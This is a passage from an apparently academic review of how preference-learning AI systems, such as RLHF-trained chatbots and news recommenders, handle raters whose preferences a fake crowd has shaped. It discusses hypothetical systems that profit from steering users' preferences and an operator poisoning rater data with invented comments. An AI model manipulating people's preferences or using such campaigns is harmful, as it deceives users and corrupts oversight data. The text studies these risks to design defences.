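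An initial preference can also lead a system to change someone in a way that makes them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but hates it once he becomes one. A system that followed his initial ratings would encourage him to become a poet, and to continue even after he hated it.

### When the world without the system is full of AI

The natural-shifts, constrained and unambiguously desirable objectives all compare the system with a world in which it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues also use this baseline to define influence, saying that a system influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have without the system.

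Even for a single system, it can be unclear what counts as doing nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The bigger problem is that other AI systems keep influencing people even when this one does nothing. Suppose another company's system will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist after the first step. The natural-shifts objective then uses the influenced Bob's ratings from the second step onwards, so this system does best by showing him conspiracy theories too. The definition does not count this as influencing him. The constrained objective is worse, since it stops the system from talking him out of his new beliefs, because doing so would make his views develop differently from how they would have without it.

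The rater is in Bob's position if the fake threads would exist whether or not the company released its chatbot. Compared with what would happen without the chatbot, her conversion counts as natural, and helping her find out about the operator counts as influence.

Several companies could also each pass the test even though their systems together change opinion a great deal. Suppose 40 per cent of a town would favour basic income if there were no chatbots, and 69 per cent do when ten chatbots all speak well of it. If nine chatbots have the same effect as ten, removing any one changes nothing. Each company can then truthfully report that its chatbot had no influence, although together the chatbots moved opinion by 29 points.

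Comparing against a world without AI would show the joint effect, but nobody can observe that world. Estimating what such a world would be like from old surveys or from people who avoid AI has the same weaknesses as estimating what raters would prefer without a fake crowd.

### Removing the reason to influence people

Another approach is to let a system affect people's preferences but not reward it for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something "delicate" if it is hard to say what a good outcome for it would be and easy to cause harm by manipulating it. Preferences and political beliefs are examples. The paper's method traces the paths by which an action can lead to reward and removes those that go through anything delicate.

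Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot can push them into a river. Taking the long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, while taking the short path once it is clear earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. They instead calculate the robot's reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. Pushing then gains the robot nothing, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

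A chatbot trained like this would have no incentive to convert the rater with a fake crowd, because it would be scored as if her preference had developed without its influence. But if an operator had already converted her this way, the chatbot would behave like the robot after the accident and give her what she now wanted.

The designer still has to decide how the person's preference would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default system, assuming some normal rate of change, or freezing the preference as it is now. Freezing it brings back the problem with initial ratings, and the other two options need a baseline. There is also an identifiability problem, because when effects last more than one step, experiments alone can't separate the effects that reached the reward through the person's preferences from those that reached it in other ways. The designer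 therefore has to add assumptions.

A system with no incentive to influence people's preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news service where people became more interested in whatever articles they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat.

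The method is therefore safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. Synthetic consensus weakens that argument, since one operator may be behind what seem to be many separate sources. A chatbot's accidental influence could then add to pressure that people have little chance of resisting.

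### Rules for acceptable change

Some later work tries to specify which changes to people's preferences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran build on Carroll and colleagues' model but argue that its most cautious objective would often lead a system to do nothing, because doing nothing always satisfies it. In their view, AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should set limits on how they do it.

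One of their limits concerns conflict within a person. A system may not push someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values too far apart. If D_t measures the disagreement between them at step t, the system must keep the total below a tolerance ε:

Σ γ^t D_t ≤ ε

Here γ is at most 1 and can give later conflicts less weight. This measure would count against a chatbot that got the rater to spend her evenings arguing online when she thought she should be with her children, but not against a fake crowd that changed all her preferences in the same direction, because those preferences would still agree with one another.

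Another limit requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, would not much regret what happened. This has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final objective, because a rater will regret little if a crowd has thoroughly changed their preferences.

Kanwal and Tran's model is better suited to dealing with false headcounts because it tracks what people believe separately from what they want. Carroll and colleagues put both into the cognitive state, so learning that two hundred neighbours don't exist looks like any other change in a person's ratings. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preference to be "epistemically grounded". Such a rule could let a chatbot correct the rater's belief about her neighbours but forbid it to invent neighbours, even if both changed her rating of basic income by the same amount.

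These proposals mostly consider one person and one system, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe the combined preferences of a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies whole populations, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and how those people are connected. Those connections matter for a fake crowd because a rater who never read its comments or used the chatbot that learned from them may still have neighbours who did.

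## Treating preferences as evidence, as votes, or not as the target

Whether a company should correct the rater's answer about basic income depends partly on why it asked her. The company may have wanted her to apply its standards, help it find something out, or take part in a decision. Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers often mix them up.

### Raters who stand in for the designers

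On the extension model, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. Designers therefore have no reason to defer to a rater they think got a case wrong. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

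If the designers prefer the balanced answer, the rater's choice of the favourable one is a mistake. It would be just as mistaken if two hundred real neighbours had persuaded her, so the company can correct it without asking whether her preference is really hers.

Testing raters against the designers' answers can still miss a mistake confined to one topic. If five of 100 test comparisons are about basic income and a rater disagrees with the designers only on those, she scores 95 per cent and easily passes. The operator could also try to influence the designers, who are far fewer than the raters. A change in the designers' instructions affects every rater's work.

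### Answers as evidence

Under the evidence model, designers treat a rater's answer as a reason to believe something. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, and a fake crowd affects the two differently.

Suppose the company wants to know whether basic income would help the economy. People who judge for themselves say yes 60 per cent of the time if it would help and 40 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. Half of those who have read the threads still judge for themselves, and the other half say yes regardless.

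| Rater | Says yes if it would help | Says yes if it wouldn't | Effect of a yes on the odds that it helps | Effect of a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't read the threads | 60% | 40% | Multiplies them by 1.5 | Divides them by 1.5 |
| Has read the threads | 80% | 70% | Multiplies them by 1.14 | Divides them by 1.5 |

A yes from someone who has read the threads is weak evidence, but a no is as strong evidence as a no from anyone else, because nobody following this crowd would say no. Suppose eight out of ten exposed raters say yes. Starting from even odds, a company that didn't know about the threads would put the odds that basic income helps at about 11 to 1, when they should be about 1.3 to 1.

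The company may not know how many people follow the crowd, so it may be unable to make this correction. But trying would not wrong the raters, since on this model their answers matter only as evidence about the policy. The company could instead consult economists or trial results.

If the company wants to know what people currently prefer, a converted rater's answer is accurate, but the sample may still be misleading. Suppose 30 per cent of the raters have read the threads, compared with 5 per cent of the country. If 69 per cent of readers and 40 per cent of everyone else choose the favourable answer, then 49 per cent of the raters will choose it, compared with 41 per cent of the country. Reweighting readers and non-readers to match their shares of the country would fix this without anyone having to decide whose preference is authentic.

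Coyne also points out that agreement between raters is a poor check on this kind of evidence, because real communities disagree. A fake crowd can make the check misleading by raising agreement. In this example, two raters who have not read the threads agree 52 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two who have. A company that treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the influenced data.

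### Answers as votes

On the authority model, raters give designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne doubts that a single rater has this authority. A group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to give their decisions weight. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

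If preferences are votes, a rater's choice counts even if someone misled her. Election officials count the ballots of people who believed a false advertisement, and most voters would be alarmed if they stopped. The company would be voting on the rater's behalf if it changed her choice to the balanced answer because she would have chosen it without the threads.

The company could still respond to the deception by telling its raters about the operator and letting them vote again. This leaves the decision with the raters, just as someone tricked into signing a contract can often choose whether to cancel it. The company can also delete synthetic respondents, since they were never entitled to vote.

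Coyne thinks authority and evidence can sometimes be combined, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives with juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. When news coverage may have misled a jury, a court can order a new trial, but it doesn't adjust the verdict for the estimated effect of the coverage.

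A critic could reply that if the operator converted most of the raters, one person has in effect made the decision, even though every vote is valid. That is a good reason to postpone or repeat the vote, but it doesn't justify the company editing individual votes.

Few companies' raters meet Coyne's conditions, since paid raters are rarely a representative sample and companies seldom say that they will defer to them. A company could also present its raters as a legislature while overruling those it disagrees with. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the raters then seem to share the blame for results the company controlled. Discounting votes as "influenced" would be a convenient way to overrule raters.

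Coyne recommends splitting up what raters judge and choosing a model for each part. When a chatbot discusses basic income, for example, what trials found is a question of evidence, and the tone is mostly up to the company. Whether the chatbot should take sides is a political question that representative raters should decide. Coyne would even have them decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, although who won is a matter of fact.

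This division would limit what the operator gains, because the threads promote basic income, not chatbots that take sides. But a rater who thinks everyone now agrees about basic income may also think a chatbot no longer needs to be balanced about it.

### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is a helpful reply, rather than whether it is what they want overall. An AI system should therefore follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and helps with hard choices without pretending one option is clearly best. Preferences would still be useful as information about people's values.

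If a chatbot followed a norm of presenting both sides of disputed policies, its answer would stay balanced no matter how many raters the threads converted. The operator would have to attack the norm itself, perhaps by inventing residents who complain that balanced chatbots are evasive. This could backfire, since a chatbot that took sides on every economic policy would sometimes take the side the operator opposes. But success would help the operator more, because one norm affects answers to thousands of prompts. Public negotiations can also attract fake participants, as the British vaping consultation apparently did.

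Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding version, in which norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, so the number of supporters matters less. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Two hundred invented supporters would add nothing to such an argument, but a single invented victim might provide grounds for rejecting a norm, so the negotiators would need to check that someone really is in the victim's position.

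Where actual negotiation is impractical, the paper suggests using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Whoever works out those norms needs to know what people care about. An AI model that learned this partly from fake comments could make concessions to people who don't exist.

Norms also depend on other people's behaviour. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to tell a norm from other rules, including whether the relevant community practises or accepts it. A fake crowd can make a rule look accepted. If real people then start to follow the rule, the acceptance becomes genuine, much as songs with falsified download counts became popular. Another test in the paper is whether the norm came from a legitimate process. That would exclude a norm started by a fake crowd, but only if someone knew how it began.

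### Asking for values instead of choices

Edelman and colleagues object that a list of preferences looks the same whether someone puts work before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Asking people to write down their values has a different weakness, because many respond with slogans they got from someone else. They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what counts as a value and how values relate to each other, without deciding which values people should have. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

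One version has had a trial. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built what they call a moral graph with 500 Americans:

1. Participants chose a difficult message to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should take into account.
2. GPT-4 interviewed them about what they pay attention to in such choices. It summarised this on a "values card", leaving out anything that mattered only as a means to something else.
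3. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one card's value to another's. Participants said whether the person had become wiser.
4. If most of them agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages by their links, then identified the values that came out on top.

The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value's position in it was fair.

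If the rater said that everyone in her town supports basic income, the interviewer would ask what she pays attention to when she thinks about the policy. She might say she looks at whether families can pay the rent without fear. That answer doesn't depend on the false headcount, and it describes something she may have cared about long before the threads. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people become familiar with a value by living by it, so values are harder to implant with a rousing speech or social pressure. They contrast this with RLHF, where a third party could sway raters by changing the political climate.

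But six weeks of reading about a night-shift nurse's rent could also teach someone to pay attention to rent. The evidence that values cards resist influence is thin. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to feel that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This shows that they were satisfied with the result, but their values could still have been shaped by others. A better test would be to show a fake crowd to a random half of the participants and compare the graphs from the two halves. The paper also leaves malicious participants for later work.

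The method itself adds some social influence. The fictional person who grows wiser in a story resembles the operator's supposed sceptic who gradually came round, though participants in the study knew the person was fictional. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and suggest using real people's stories in future. PageRank also passes support along the arrows, so reversing one comparison between highly ranked values could matter more than reversing several others.

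The crowd might influence a rater's choice of answer even if it hasn't influenced her values card. Two people who both care about whether families can pay the rent will choose different answers if one of them thinks basic income would drive rents up. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could be trained on the graph by having human raters or a language model judge how well each answer fits the relevant card. An operator who had influenced those raters' beliefs about rent would still affect the result.

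Edelman and colleagues also hope to distinguish improvements in people's values from manipulation. One sign of improvement is that a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. A rater who used to consider only the cost of basic income and now also considers poverty seems to meet this test. But if the operator had campaigned against basic income, a rater who used to consider only poverty might now also consider cost, and she would meet the test too.

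### Governing how preferences form

Besides their limits on inner conflict and regret, Kanwal and Tran propose one on how much an AI system may influence someone's preferences. If θ_t is a person's preferences at step t, the influence at that step is the distance between what θ_t would be on average with the system and what it would be under a baseline:

Δ_t = distance(average θ_t with the system, average θ_t under the baseline)

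Δ_t may never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of all the Δ_t may not exceed a budget B.

Suppose the threads have raised the rater's chance of choosing the favourable answer to 69 per cent, and hearing about the operator from the chatbot would lower it to 45 per cent. If the baseline is her life without the chatbot, the distance is 24 points, and a 10-point limit would prevent the chatbot from telling her. The distance is zero if the baseline instead includes a well-informed friend who would have told her anyway. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open. They accept that comparing with no intervention doesn't work when people's existing preferences already reflect some harm.

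Another limit concerns factual errors that affect what people want. For each relevant belief b, the system's actions must satisfy:

expected error in b at step t + 1 ≤ error in b at step t

This rule would stop the chatbot from telling a newcomer that nearly the whole town supports basic income. But if the rater already believes it, the chatbot could repeat the claim without making her any more mistaken. Kanwal and Tran say a system may also help reduce errors, but the rule doesn't require it. The company also needs a reliable figure for the town's real opinion, and a survey full of synthetic respondents could make her false belief look accurate.

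These rules bind the company's chatbot but not the operator, who has no reason to follow them. The rules could still stop the chatbot from passing the operator's influence on to new people. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the technical problems get harder when people's preferences affect one another, which is how social proof works.

### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, avoids asking which preferences are authentic. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposed a standard for economic arrangements that doesn't require people to have coherent preferences. *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, his later reply to the economist Christian Schubert, describes this standard as people's opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. He contrasts a sovereign, who expresses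 her will and is obeyed, with someone who reports a preference for an observer to weigh. A company that discounts the rater's answer is treating her as someone who reports a preference.

Sugden was writing about markets and public policy, but a chatbot company could apply the idea by letting each user choose between balanced and one-sided answers. The rater would get the favourable answer for as long as she wanted it, and could switch if she found out about the operator. Her neighbours could have balanced answers throughout. Three or four exposed raters could no longer decide what everyone else gets, and the company wouldn't need to estimate how much the crowd had influenced them.

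The crowd could still influence what each person picks, and Sugden's criterion would count that choice whether the reasons for it were good or bad. Invented complaints could also persuade the company to drop balanced answers, leaving users with fewer options. Markets offer some protection because only real people pay for subscriptions, but invented neighbours may have persuaded some of them. Many users will never change the settings, so someone has to choose a default. Some decisions can't be left to each user, such as whether a chatbot should help someone write two hundred fake comments.

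Schubert's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that Sugden's ideal person never wants to restrict her future choices. Before the campaign, the rater might have wanted a chatbot that would refuse to give her one-sided political answers even if she later asked for them. Sugden accepts that people sometimes want such restrictions, for instance to resist addictive products, but considers these cases exceptional. They may become more common if people expect others to use fake crowds to change their minds.

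### Preferences as a check on designers

All these alternatives require someone, often the company, to make decisions that raters used to influence: writing the norms, deciding what counts as a value, picking the baseline or drawing up the list of options. Coyne warns that leaving decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of "a tyranny of creator values" if a developer builds one powerful system meant to serve everyone's combined preferences. A developer could also write its own values into a list of norms. Preference data gives outsiders a way to object, even if they can't say which norm is wrong.

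Influenced data can still serve this purpose when a large majority disagrees with the designers. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer balanced answers without the crowd's influence, but the designers have decided that the chatbot should support basic income. If half the raters have read the threads, and the threads sway them as much as in the earlier example (β = 1.2), recorded support for balanced answers falls to about 67 per cent. That figure is too low, but the designers can still see from it that most people disagree with them. If the original support were 55 per cent, it would fall to about 41 per cent, and the data would wrongly suggest that most people agree with the designers.

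The check also depends on raters being free to disagree with the designers. A company loses most of the check if it hires only people who share its views, and the same could slowly happen if it drops raters whenever it suspects a fake crowd.
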